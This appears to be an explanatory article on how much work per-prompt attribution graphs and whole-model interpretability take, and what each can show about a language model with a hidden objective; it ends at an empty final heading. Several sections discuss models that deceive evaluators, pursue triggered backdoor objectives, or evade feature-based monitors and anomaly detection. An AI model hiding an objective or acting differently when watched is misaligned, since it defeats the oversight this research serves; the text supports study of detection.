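# Measuring interpretability effort: explaining single inputs or reverse-engineering the whole model

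## What it means to explain one output and to explain a whole model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs, in terms a person can follow. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. A whole-model account is a description of this kind, which covers what all of a model's weights compute and holds for every input. Much of the recent work on large language models aims for something smaller, a per-input explanation, which describes how a model produced one output from one prompt.

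People who plan or judge safety research have reason to ask how much work it takes to explain one output or a whole model. Suppose a developer wants to rule out that a model has a hidden objective, a goal it pursues without disclosing it and that ordinary testing may not reveal. The developer can ask how long it takes to explain one suspicious answer, or to account for every weight. The first figure can't be converted into the second, because the two kinds of work produce different things.

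### Weights, activations and features

A language model works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes between prompt and output, and they change with the prompt. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position using many simple units called neurons. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe how every layer reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. Because this sharing is linear, multiplying out the weights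 between any two layers, however far apart, gives a fixed "virtual weight" for the direct connection between them.

Many neurons stand for more than one thing, which makes them hard to use as units of explanation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, or a learned unit standing for such a direction, that tends to correspond to a concept people can name.

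The usual explanation for the mixed neurons is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons and weights. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours represented in only two dimensions. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so some must overlap. As a result, a readout along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping feature that is active on the same input, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call interference in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Superposition can still be useful if each feature is rarely active, because interference is then rare too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks, with the caveat that it was very unclear what carried over to real ones.

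To recover features from superposition, researchers train a second network. A transcoder is trained to imitate an MLP layer using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which imitates all the MLP layers together and lets a feature at one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers. Replacing the MLP layers with the CLT gives a replacement model, in which researchers can trace features from prompt to output. Whatever the CLT fails to reproduce on a prompt goes into error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The paper's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, has 30 million features, of which an average of 235, or about one in 130,000, are active at any one token.

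With a transcoder in hand, the direct influence of a feature *s* on a later feature *t*, for an input *x*, splits into two factors:

influence of *s* on *t* = a_s(x) × V_st

Here a_s(x) is how active *s* is on that input, and V_st is the virtual weight between the two features. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) calls the first factor input-dependent and the second input-invariant. Paths through attention layers add further terms, which also vary with the prompt. A per-input explanation uses the products a_s(x)V_st for one *x*. A whole-model explanation needs V_st for every pair of features, as well as the conditions under which each feature becomes active. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that transcoders suit both uses.

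### Tracing a run and reading the program

A short program makes the difference concrete. This one quotes a price for sending a parcel:

```
def quote(weight, day, month):
    price = 5 + 2 * weight
    if day == 29 and month == 2:
        price = 3 * price
    return price
```

For a parcel of 4 kilograms on 7 October, the program returns 13. A trace of that run lists the calculation, the date test, which fails, and the return. The trace correctly and completely explains why the answer was 13, but it does not include the line that triples the price. Someone who traces a thousand runs on randomly chosen dates has about an even chance of never seeing that line run, though they could find it immediately by reading the program's five lines of source code.

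In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal essay from June 2022, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program, its architecture to the machine that runs the program, its activations to the contents of memory, and its features to variables. He argues for reading the program because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input length, so no one can go through them case by case, whereas the code is a finite description that covers them all. He also warns that the largest models of the time had hundreds of billions of weights, and he expects reverse-engineering them to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. The parcel example makes the whole-model approach look easier than it is, because its source is short and its variables have names, while a network's weights are more like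 a binary file with every name removed.

The program analogy also makes the per-input approach look more informative than it is. The program trace at least shows that some test on the date took place. An attribution graph, which shows how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt, by default includes only the features that were active. A feature that responds to a rare trigger is inactive on ordinary prompts. Its activation a_s(x) is zero, so every product containing it is zero, and the feature does not appear in the graph.

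In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues use the same comparison, describing attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y for any x and y. Researchers who have found such general algorithms have often done so by studying many related prompts together.

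### From reading weights to tracing prompts

Circuit research began with studying a network's weights to work out how it computes. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, asked what they could learn by spending thousands of hours tracing every neuron in a network and its connections. Their best-known case is a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves at different angles. Each takes its input mainly from cruder curve and line detectors in earlier layers, and the positive weights from an early curve detector to a later one are arranged in the shape of the curve. To check their description, the researchers used it to set a curve detector's weights by hand, and the resulting behaviour was close to the original's.

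The same project ran into a persistent obstacle, which is that each neuron has a long tail of small incoming weights that is impractical to inspect. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) therefore generally looked at the largest weights. They did not know how much the small weights contributed to a neuron's behavior, but suspected from the mixed neurons that it might be a good deal. Later that year, Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to language models, but only to toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They had had much less success with MLP layers, and called this a major weakness of their work.

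The attribution graphs that Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025 used transcoders to include the MLP layers, and each graph explains the model's output on a single prompt. One of their examples is the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". The graph runs from features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for their first letters, to features that promote the finished acronym. A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues write that the "North Star" of circuit research is to produce "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid", and they say that their own work falls short of this because each graph is valid only locally.

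In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (July 2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly write that avoiding interference weights was the "primary motivation" for studying attribution graphs, which cover single prompts. Interference weights are virtual weights that exist because features share space, and they do nothing useful for the model's predictions. Most of them drop out on a single prompt because most features are inactive, but in a global map they all remain, mixed in with the connections that matter. The note is informal, and the researchers ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence, but they are a good source on why they chose their own method.

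Some explanations cover a domain, which is more than one prompt but much less than the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues took 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, kept only the features active on at least ten of them, and looked at the virtual weights between those features. Most of the remaining connections made sense, and together they formed a more general version of the circuit in the graph for a single sum.

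Researchers have since continued to study both individual prompts and the weights themselves. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) builds its graphs with the March 2025 algorithm and limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. Shi and colleagues list decomposing trained weights as one of four families of methods for recovering features.

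### What an estimate has to count

The cost of per-input explanations has a part that falls due once and a part that recurs. The fixed cost *F* is work done once per model, chiefly training the transcoder. The marginal cost *c* is the work that each further input requires: computing the graph, labelling and grouping its features, and testing the resulting story by intervening in the model. For *N* inputs,

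per-input total = F + N·c

Ameisen and colleagues describe the compute for training a CLT as an up-front requirement that is spread over later uses. For the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a Google model with public weights, they estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features takes roughly 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. That comes to 21 chip-hours per graph over ten graphs, or about 13 minutes per graph over a thousand. The work needed for each additional graph does not shrink in this way unless something learned on one prompt saves work on the next.

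For a whole-model account, let *n* be the number of features, *d* the cost of describing one, *m* the number of connections that need checking and *k* the cost of checking one:

whole-model total = n·d + m·k

If the features come from a transcoder, this total also includes *F*. Without a shortcut, *m* is the number of pairs of features, which grows with the square of *n*. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs. In the note on interference weights, Olah and colleagues worry that CLTs will eventually need billions of features, and increasing *n* a hundredfold multiplies the number of pairs by ten thousand.

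*n* depends on how researchers decompose the model, unlike the number of layers, which is fixed. The CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku ranged from 300,000 to 30 million features, depending on the size researchers chose, and the larger ones did not simply add features to the smaller ones' list. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during", no single feature was active on all twelve, and the features became narrower as the CLT grew. Researchers who estimate the whole-model total therefore have to state which decomposition they assume.

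Each of these efforts combines expert hours, compute and AI labour, meaning work done by language models that experts would otherwise do. Expert hours have been hard to eliminate. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels for features but generally found human labels more reliable, and no automatic method of grouping features covered all the cases they needed. That was their experience in early 2025, so an estimate that relies on AI labour should include its date. Reporting the three resources separately is also better than combining them into one total, because the number of model hours equivalent to an expert hour is uncertain and will change.

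A count of hours is meaningful only with a definition of a finished explanation. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues pruned the same graph to different sizes and computed a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than error nodes. Nodes removed by pruning also counted as error. The score was 0.58 with 27 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.87 with 236. If reading time is proportional to the number of nodes, the 236-node graph takes more than four times as long to read as the 55-node graph.

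The choice of score also matters. The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because it counts only influence that can be traced from the prompt to the output without starting at an error node. On another prompt, a graph built with a CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and one built with separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

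Whole-model work needs a standard for *d*, the description of a feature, and an easy standard can mislead here too. On the addition problems, Ameisen and colleagues could plot exactly when each feature is active, and they found that they had mislabelled several by relying on examples of text alone. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The description of the curve detectors in InceptionV1 met a much higher standard, with seven separate lines of evidence, including the reconstruction by hand. Olah and colleagues still wrote that these arguments do not fully exclude rare secondary cases in which the neurons fire for something other than a curve. Such cases hardly matter for understanding how the network detects curves, but a search for a hidden objective is a search for rare cases, so the planned effort would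 have to include ruling them out.

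## Which safety questions each kind of explanation can answer

Safety questions differ in how many inputs they cover. A developer who asks why a model deleted a file in one session is asking about one input. Asking how often the model flatters its users covers the inputs that users typically send, and asking whether any input would lead it to act on a hidden objective covers every input it could receive.

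| Question | Inputs it covers | Per-input explanations | Whole-model account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model do this? | One | One explanation can answer it | Can answer it, with far more work |
| How often does this mechanism operate? | Those that users typically send | A random sample gives an estimate | Gives the conditions under which it operates, but not how often they arise |
| Would the model act on a hidden objective on any input? | All possible inputs | One example proves that it would; a clean sample cannot prove that it never would | Could in principle settle it either way |

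A per-input explanation suits the question about the deleted file, as long as the computation that mattered is not in the error nodes. Developers should check that they are asking about only one input. For example, asking whether the model would have deleted the file if it had believed nobody was watching introduces a second input, which needs its own explanation.

Answering questions about frequency requires data on how people use the model, which its weights do not contain. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by a researcher at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. This has to be measured because nobody can work it out from a mechanism.

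### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a developer draws *N* inputs independently from the model's normal traffic, explains the output on each, and finds no sign of a hidden objective. Let *p* be the share of that traffic on which the objective is at work, and suppose for now that an explanation always reveals it when it is. A random input shows nothing with probability 1 − p, so all *N* show nothing with probability (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

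(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean sample would occur less than one time in twenty. Medical researchers use the same bound when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact version, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), and warn against concluding from a small clean trial that a treatment is harmless. In their example, none of seven patients had hearing loss, from which one can conclude only that the rate of hearing loss is below 31%, at 90% confidence.

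Explanations can also miss an objective that is at work. If each one reveals it with probability *s*, a random input reveals it with probability s·p instead of p, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(sN)

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to check the same two things when a study reports no harm: how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Veterinary tests can also miss infected animals, and *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists formulas that account for this.

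With 1,000 clean explanations, the bound is 0.3% if *s* = 1 and 1.2% if *s* = 0.25. On a service that handles a million conversations a day, the objective could therefore be active in up to 3,000 or 12,000 of them, respectively. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million clean explanations if *s* = 1 and 12 million if *s* = 0.25.

The bound is weaker still for any particular use of the model. In drug safety, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, researchers can apply the 3/N rule to subgroups such as a single age range or sex. If only 50 of the 1,000 explained inputs are coding tasks the model carries out unsupervised, the bound for those tasks is about 6%, even with *s* = 1.

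The formula with *s* also assumes that a miss on one input does not make a miss on the next more likely. This is doubtful when all the explanations depend on one transcoder, because if it has no feature for the objective, every explanation will miss it. A method that always catches a quarter of possible objectives and never catches the rest has an average *s* of 0.25, but a clean sample is at least 75% likely whatever the value of *p*, so no number of explanations gives a useful upper bound on *p*. A developer who quotes a value for *s* therefore needs to say whether it describes repeated attempts to find one objective or an average over many objectives.

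### Inputs unlike the sample

These bounds apply only to the traffic the developer sampled from. If the traffic changes but no input becomes more than *k* times as likely as before, the bound rises to at most 3k/(sN). With *k* = 5, for example, a bound of 0.3% would rise to at most 1.5%. The sample gives no bound for inputs that could not have occurred in the old traffic, because no such *k* exists for them.

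A model with a hidden objective may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director writes that AI systems are already fully aware when developers are evaluating them. On this argument, a system that pursued only the widest possible deployment would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. It could then misbehave often in use even if it never did so in the test sample.

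The 3/N rule is safer in medicine, because being in a trial doesn't make a patient's side effects less likely. In the personal account of ARC's work, the researcher makes a similar distinction between the world and the model. He is willing to rely on samples to learn what kinds of input occur, but not to learn how the model handles inputs he hasn't seen. He reasons that training has heavily optimised the model's weights to look good to people and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the world in that way.

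Testing every possible input would avoid the problem. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, a paper on animal disease, states that being certain a population is free from infection requires testing every individual with a perfect test. This is impractical for livestock and far less feasible for language models, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts.

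### Where a hidden objective could be

How much either kind of explanation can detect depends on whether and when the model represents the objective. The model could represent it on ordinary inputs or only after a rare trigger, or it could have no feature for it.

An objective that the model represents on ordinary inputs is the easiest to find. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes an imaginary model that has learned to predict videos but whose objective is to maximise the number of paperclips. It predicts accurately during training because it has worked out that its survival depends on it. The objective is therefore active on every training input, although every output looks normal. If each per-input explanation had an independent 25% chance of revealing the objective, eleven explanations would give a better than 95% chance of finding it.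 A whole-model account would also include the objective, but would take much more work to produce. The main risk with both methods is that somebody sees the feature and gives it an innocent label, such as "planning ahead".

If the model represents the objective only after a rare trigger, explanations of ordinary inputs omit it, just as they omit the tripled price in the parcel program. A developer who relies on these explanations must already have a triggering input or find one by other means. A whole-model account does not need the trigger, which is the strongest argument for making one, but an account built on a transcoder can lose this advantage. Researchers train a transcoder on a sample of text, and if the trigger never occurs in that sample, the transcoder cannot learn the features that represent the objective. The account can then cover every feature the transcoder learned and still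 omit the objective.

Access to the weights does not guarantee success either. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 result that an attacker can plant a behaviour that no efficient method can detect, even with a complete description of the model. The result concerns deliberate planting and doesn't show that ordinary training hides anything so well.

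A model with no separate feature for its objective might still pursue it through the combined effect of many ordinary parts. For example, a shipping program might have one common rule that splits an order into a parcel for each item and another that rounds each parcel's weight up to a whole kilogram. Together they would charge a customer who orders ten 100-gram items for ten kilograms instead of one, though no line of the program mentions overcharging. A trace of that order would contain everything needed to explain the price, but the reader would have to notice how the rules combine. Per-input explanations of a language model would have the same weakness. Every feature in the graph could have a correct, unalarming label, so *s* would be low. A whole-model account that covered the connections as well as the features would contain the objective, but readers would still have to recognise it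 among trillions of connections.

### Listing every feature

The best-known proposal for answering questions about all inputs is enumerative safety, the hope of showing that a model is safe by listing all its features or mechanisms and finding none that is dangerous. In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* described listing every feature as a promising way to gain confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. Checking the full list would let researchers make statements about the whole model, and might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for. The paper rejects a local version of the plan, in which researchers would understand the model separately on many narrow kinds of input, because safety claims have to hold for all inputs, including those outside the usual range.

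Machine learning is usually concerned with average performance over some range of inputs. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) contrasted this with claims such as "a model will never lie", which are about the worst case, including inputs outside that range. He suggested that a complete set of features might let researchers cover all of a model's behaviour "in some sense" by enumerating the features. He called this vague and highly speculative, and said it depended on solving both superposition and the problem of scale.

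One objection is that a list of features leaves out how they combine. Any model that knows about the world needs features for lying and manipulation to understand novels and news reports, even if it has no hidden objective, so finding a feature for deception proves little. A search for such features would also miss deception that arises from a combination of harmless features, like the overcharging in the shipping program.

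The 2022 paper partly anticipated this. It noted that the absence of a deception feature was not quite the claim researchers wanted, and that they might instead show that no such feature takes part in certain circuits. This is a good reply, but it takes more effort, because listing features requires only the n·d part of the whole-model total, while claims about circuits also require the m·k part, for checking connections. The claim would also still start from the deception features, so it would not cover an objective that has no feature of its own.

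Another reply is that features may be organised in ways that reduce the work. Olah points out that many features in vision models belong to families whose members differ in one variable, such as orientation, and that the connections between them follow the same pattern. He compares this to a large database, which people can understand because it has a structure. There is less evidence for language models. He mentions neurons that seem to respond to a particular token in a particular language, and says that superposition has made such structure much harder to find. Regular patterns would also help least with exceptions, and a hidden objective might well be one.

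### Watching for features of concern

In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe for a given use. The sketches concern an imaginary future model that might be able to sabotage its developer's work, hide its behaviour until deployment, or undermine the people and systems that oversee it. One relies on mechanistic interpretability, and all its procedures and results are hypothetical. According to the post, none of the three fully succeeds.

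The imaginary developers first learn a dictionary of features for every layer. They list human concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas. To find matching features, they have a weaker model label all the features, and they observe which ones activate when they instruct the main model to misbehave or push its activations toward misbehavior. They then examine the candidates by hand and separate features of moderate concern, such as deception, which may fire in harmless contexts, from features of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, which should almost never do so. If a feature of high concern fires while the model is in use, the system ends the session, and if this happens more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model. They never train the model on these features, since that could teach it to avoid activating them.

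This plan is more modest than enumerative safety because it does not require the features to accurately describe how the model works, or the developers to prove that the model has no hidden objective. Because the system checks every input in deployment, the developers also avoid the limit on what they can learn from a sample, but they still depend on *s*, the chance that the monitor fires when the objective is active.

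To estimate that chance, the imaginary developers test the method on three models deliberately built to misbehave. Features of concern fire in every instance of misbehaviour, and switching them off prevents it. Even these ideal results would be weak evidence. By Carter and Woolson's exact formula, three successes out of three show only that the failure rate across such models is below 63%, and lowering that bound to below 5% would take 59 successes out of 59. The calculation also assumes that the test models are a random sample of the ways a model could go wrong, which they are not. Anthropic makes the related point that real misalignment might arise through different mechanisms.

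The sketch addresses missing features separately. The developers estimate how many training examples it takes to plant a triggered behaviour reliably, and how many repetitions the dictionary needs to learn a feature. They then train the dictionary on enough of the model's training data to pick up anything planted that way. They expect an accidental objective to need more examples than a planted one, which would make it easier to catch. Anthropic concedes that the two estimates might not be favourable, or that the dictionary might need an unreasonable amount of data.

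Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, questioned an earlier step, finding the features of high concern. By definition, these features almost never fire on harmless data, but a dictionary generally learns only features that occur in its data, and automatic labelling requires examples of a feature firing. The developers must therefore get examples of bad behaviour elsewhere, such as from prompts that ask for it, transcripts of harmful behaviour, or an earlier version of the model without safety training. These examples help only if the same features fire when the deployed model misbehaves of its own accord. Researchers could perhaps collect enough evidence to think this likely, but high confidence would be much harder to reach. Features of moderate concern are easier to find, because a model has harmless occasions to lie, such as when playing a dishonest car salesman.

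The sketch's author agreed that the problem was open. The sketch had already listed a related limitation, that a feature for harmful plans would fire when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. One suggested remedy is to combine features in a rule that sounds the alarm when a harmful plan is active and no feature attributes it to a fictional character. This would reduce false alarms, but it wouldn't give the developers examples of a harmful plan that the model itself intends to carry out.

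### Checking each input against a reference explanation

Mechanistic anomaly detection does not require knowing in advance what a dangerous feature looks like. In the 2022 post that introduced the paperclip example, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center proposed explaining why a model behaves as it does on a set of trusted inputs, then checking whether that explanation still holds on each new input. If it does not, the system raises an alarm, even if the output looks good.

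His main example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In the trusted data, the diamond always appears on camera because it is there. A thief could produce the same image by substituting a fake or tampering with the equipment, but light reflecting off a diamond that stayed in place would no longer explain it. For a new input *x*, the method takes a number *f(x)* computed from the model's output and measures how much of its difference from the average comes from the mechanisms that explain its variation on the trusted inputs. It should flag an input only if the model handles it abnormally, regardless of how unusual the input itself looks.

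This division of work falls between explaining each input separately and explaining the whole model. The reference explanation has to be produced only once and cover only the trusted inputs. Each later check would be automatic and would work even if nobody understood the explanation.

The method is best suited to detecting an objective that depends on a rare trigger, because triggered behaviour would use a mechanism that the reference explanation lacks. The Alignment Research Center expected recognising a trigger when it appears to be "radically easier" than finding it in the model beforehand. Christiano and colleagues later studied this task as a game. An attacker alters a function so that its output changes on a randomly chosen trigger and on at most a small share ε of other inputs. A defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the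 trigger, and must tell which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/VC, where VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of the given type can assign yes-or-no answers in every possible combination. The defender uses the function's answers on other inputs to predict its answer on the one in question, then compares the prediction with the actual answer. A rarer alteration is easier to detect this way because it leaves more of the other answers reliable, but it is harder to find by explaining a random sample, which is less likely to include an affected input. With realistic computing power, the defender has no general guarantee. Christiano and colleagues show, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for one very broad class of functions, though a fast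 one exists for simple decision trees.

A different difficulty arises when the model represents its objective on ordinary inputs. If the paperclip model predicts accurately in training because this serves its goal, and lies in deployment because that serves the same goal, then the goal is part of the normal explanation for both. Christiano hopes that the two behaviours still differ in what makes the answers vary. In training, the model always decides to be honest and its answers vary with its beliefs, whereas in deployment they vary with its strategy. It is far from clear that an automatic check could detect this difference without also flagging new but harmless behaviour, such as stopping a thief who uses an unfamiliar tool.

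Experiments so far give limited support. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors on the internal features of "quirky" language models, which are trained to behave differently in certain contexts. They tried many kinds of feature and scoring rule, and the detectors separated anomalous from normal inputs well on some tasks but not all.

On the theoretical side, the personal account of ARC's research reports in 2026 that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the work is mostly "on the back burner" while the centre studies why models perform well at all. *Returning to ARC* also says that finding explanations is probably the bottleneck, and gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

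## Measuring the work of explaining one prompt

How tightly a clean sample limits a hidden objective depends on how many outputs a developer can explain and how likely each explanation is to reveal the objective. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) bears on both. It describes Anthropic's use of attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, and reports roughly how long the work took and how often it succeeded.

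Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would probably reach the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. Both methods give the same output, so the researchers had to look at the model's computation to tell them apart.

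| Step | Type of cost | Who or what does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Train the transcoder | Fixed | Computers, after engineers set up the run |
| Freeze attention patterns and normalisation | Marginal | Computers |
| Add error nodes | Marginal | Computers |
| Compute how features influence each other | Marginal | Computers |
| Prune the graph | Marginal | Computers |
| Label the features | Marginal, though later prompts can reuse some labels | People |
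| Group related features | Marginal | People |
| Test the explanation by intervention | Marginal | People and computers |

### From the prompt to a tested explanation

Researchers train the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) once for each model. At each layer ℓ, it computes:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ lists the activation of each feature at that layer, and ŷ^ℓ is the CLT's estimate of the MLP output. JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W to shrink the squared difference between ŷ^ℓ and the real MLP output, while a penalty keeps most features inactive.

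Everything else happens separately for each prompt. The researchers run the model on the Dallas prompt and record its attention patterns, which set how much each token position draws on each earlier one. They also record the factors by which the normalisation layers rescale the activations, and then hold both sets of values fixed. With the CLT standing in for the MLP layers, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple multiplication. A graph built this way can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model moved it.

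Ameisen and colleagues then add error nodes for whatever the CLT missed. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. The error nodes guarantee this, so the identical output isn't evidence that the two models use the same mechanisms. The researchers compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which fits a curve closely near one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

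Next, a program computes how much each active feature contributes to each later one. It works backwards through the model from one target feature at a time, so the number of backward passes grows in proportion to the number of active features. If each word of the Dallas prompt is one token and the colon is another, the prompt has ten tokens. At the average of 235 active features per token, the graph would start with about 2,350 features and up to 2.8 million connections.

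Pruning reduces this to the nodes with the most influence on the output, including influence that passes through other nodes. The algorithm ignores whether a connection is positive or negative and rescales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output "Austin" gets 0.6 of its input from a "say Austin" feature, 0.3 from a "Texas" feature and 0.1 from an error node, and that "say Austin" gets half of its own input from "Texas". Then

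influence of "Texas" on the output = 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6

For a whole graph, if the matrix A holds the rescaled connections, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically keeps one node in ten and one connection in 500, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Ameisen and colleagues set these thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary.

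Most of the remaining work is manual. To label a feature, a researcher reads passages of text on which it is active and checks which output tokens it promotes. Features close to the input or output, such as one for a particular word or one that promotes a particular answer, are usually easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take longer. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph is active on text about law and government in Texas, but only the Texas part of its meaning matters for this prompt.

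The researchers group features that play the same role on the prompt into "supernodes". In the simplified Dallas diagram, a "Dallas" group promotes a "Texas" group, and "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", which suggests that the model uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time. Ameisen and colleagues found the grouping laborious and thought it probably lost information.

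The explanation so far describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. The researchers settled their labels and groups before looking at the results. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave completions that were not capitals. They then built a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from that graph, the model answered "Sacramento".

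The direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to appear in such a test, because the test uses the same fixed weights as the graph. Effects further along, especially the change in the model's answer, are better evidence that the original model works the way the graph suggests.

The Oakland swap also means that even this simple explanation took more than one prompt. The interpretability company Goodfire needed many more to explain how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the researchers selected features from the graph for that prompt, then ran about 100 versions with different years to find out what the features did.

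### What the transcoder costs

Ameisen and colleagues published compute estimates for training CLTs on two sizes of Gemma 2. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open-source training library, reports that a training run on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, took 17 hours on eight H100 chips.

| Model | CLT features | Training tokens | H100-hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 | Estimate |
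| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 | Estimate |
| Llama 3.2 1B | About 1 million | 300 million | 136 | Actual run |

The larger Gemma model has 4.5 times as many parameters as the smaller one, but its CLT takes 18 times as much compute to train. Its assumed training run has 2.5 times as many features and three times as many tokens, which multiplies the compute by 7.5. Most of the remaining increase comes from the size of each feature, since a feature in a deeper and wider model writes to more layers, and each layer is wider.

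Real runs may take more compute than these estimates. Scaling the Gemma 2 2B estimate down to the Llama run's number of features and tokens gives about 33 chip-hours. The actual run took about four times that, even though the Llama model is smaller. One likely reason is that the estimates assume the chips reach half their theoretical maximum speed. Ameisen and colleagues give no compute figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they trained its largest CLT on about 16 billion tokens, over five times as many as they assumed for Gemma 2 9B.

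Researchers who work on a popular open model may not need to train transcoders themselves. When Anthropic released its graph tools to the public, the graphs for Gemma used transcoders from an earlier project, GemmaScope, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). A developer with a new private model has no existing transcoders to reuse.

A transcoder might also be unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of the CLT case studies with the model's own neurons and reports analogous results. Using neurons would avoid the main one-time effort, training the transcoder. But according to the paper, neurons tend to be harder to interpret than learned features, so labelling could take longer on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did substantially worse than transcoders on reconstruction and interpretability,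 but they expected graphs made from neurons to be useful too.

### Hours per prompt

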